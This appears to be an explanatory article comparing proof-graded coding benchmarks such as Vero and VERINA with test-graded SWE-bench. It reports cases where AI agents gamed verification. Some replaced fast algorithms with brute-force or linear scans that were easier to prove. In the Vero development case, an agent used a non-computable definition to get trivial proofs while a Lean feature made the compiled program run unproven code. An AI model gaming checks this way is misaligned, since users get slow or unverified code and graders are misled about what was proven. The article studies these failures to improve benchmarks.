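None of Vero's specifications limits how long a program may take. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced the original algorithm with one that was easier to verify. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases with their own code, but only 201 with the original code.

Three of the five cases concern the same library, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method that takes 409 lines of Lean and is hard to reason about. Three agents wrote 164 lines that try every possible assignment and keep the cheapest. This meets the specification, which asks only for the cheapest assignment. There are about 3.6 million assignments to try for 10 workers and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20, which would take 77 years at a billion per second.

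In the other two cases, the agent did what a sensible programmer would do and called Lean's built-in merge sort instead of writing its own. A sixth example, which the study discusses separately, is more typical of the problem. GPT-5.5 replaced the binary search in a library for sorted lists with a scan from the start of the list. It then proved all 49 specifications, compared with 24 for the original code, but a lookup among a million items may now take a million comparisons instead of about 20.

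A formal specification could cover speed if the program counted its comparisons and a postcondition limited the count. This needs an agreed formal model of how much each operation adds to the total, and the original projects don't supply one. For VERINA and AlgoVeri, *P³* instead adds a plain-English instruction about the algorithm or its speed and doesn't count solutions that ignore it. A benchmark could also run each program on large inputs with a time limit, as contest sites do.

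### What the tasks leave out

Speed is one of several parts of a programmer's job that these benchmarks don't test. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, covers some of the others. It gives an agent a bug report or feature request from a public Python project, along with the project's code. The agent changes the code, and SWE-bench runs the project's tests to check whether the change works.

| Part of the work | Proof-graded projects | SWE-bench |
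|---|---|---|
| Working out what the user wants | No, the specification is fixed | Partly, from the report |
| Changing existing code | No | Yes |
| Finding the relevant code | In Vero, but not in VeruSAGE-Bench | Yes |
| Designing the program's structure | Little, since the functions are fixed | Little |
| Being right on inputs that nobody tested | Yes, as far as the specification goes | No |

The first row is important because models in CodeSpecBench usually failed to turn real fault reports into adequate specifications. Yang and colleagues also say they have no evidence that models can break a project's overall goal into the right specification for each function.

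Cost is also a problem when existing code changes. If proving one function costs tens of dollars and the proof breaks whenever someone edits the function, few teams will pay for proofs. Ye and colleagues list maintenance as a subject for future benchmarks.

Like specifications, tests can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a bug report says that a program crashes on an empty file. One programmer may fix this by returning an empty list, and another by showing an error message. Tests based on the first fix may reject the second, although the bug report allows both. The same tests may accept a patch that still crashes on a file containing one blank line.

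SWE-bench has had these problems. In 2024 OpenAI asked software developers to review the benchmark's tasks, and they flagged many for unclear reports or for tests that could reject a valid fix. OpenAI then released a smaller, reviewed set called SWE-bench Verified. But reviewers miss mistakes in tests, just as they do in specifications.

In proof-graded tasks, a proof can also be about something other than the code that runs. While Ye and colleagues were developing Vero, an agent defined a function for finding the shortest route through a network as the shortest possible length, without saying how to compute it. Lean accepts such a definition in a proof, although no computer can run it. The agent then used a Lean feature to make the compiled program run a real route-finding algorithm instead. The proofs were trivial and didn't cover that algorithm. Tests didn't expose the substitution, because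 the algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks tried. Vero's grader now rejects any code that uses this feature.

### Comparing the two kinds of score

VERINA and VeriContest use tests to grade the code and a verifier to grade the proofs for the same problems. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5's first attempts in spring 2026 gave correct code for nearly every problem but few correct proofs, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had completed every proof in one version of the set. The low proof score in spring was therefore a poor measure of how well models could program, and mostly reflected how well they could write proofs and how many attempts they had.

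Vero's results support the same conclusion. Runs that completed a project contained about as much code as runs that didn't, but about twice as much proof. Agents usually settled on their code in the first half of the run and spent the rest on proofs. When they got stuck on a proof, they kept trying new proof steps and rarely changed the code.

Having to write the code still lowered scores in some projects. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for a data-compression library when it received working code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty, so the project didn't compile and it scored zero.

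Finding out whether a high proof score predicts success at ordinary programming would require scoring many models on both a proof-graded set and a test-graded set such as SWE-bench, then comparing the rankings. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report this comparison. Rankings can differ even between proof-graded sets. With the same planning method, GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 on VERINA (77.2% against 74.6%) but worse on Lean4Commit0 (18.5% against 22.2%), though these gaps are small and come from single runs.

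Another approach would be to grade the same real-world issues both ways. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) cites a paper, *SWE-Proof*, about whether language models can resolve such issues with machine-checked proofs.
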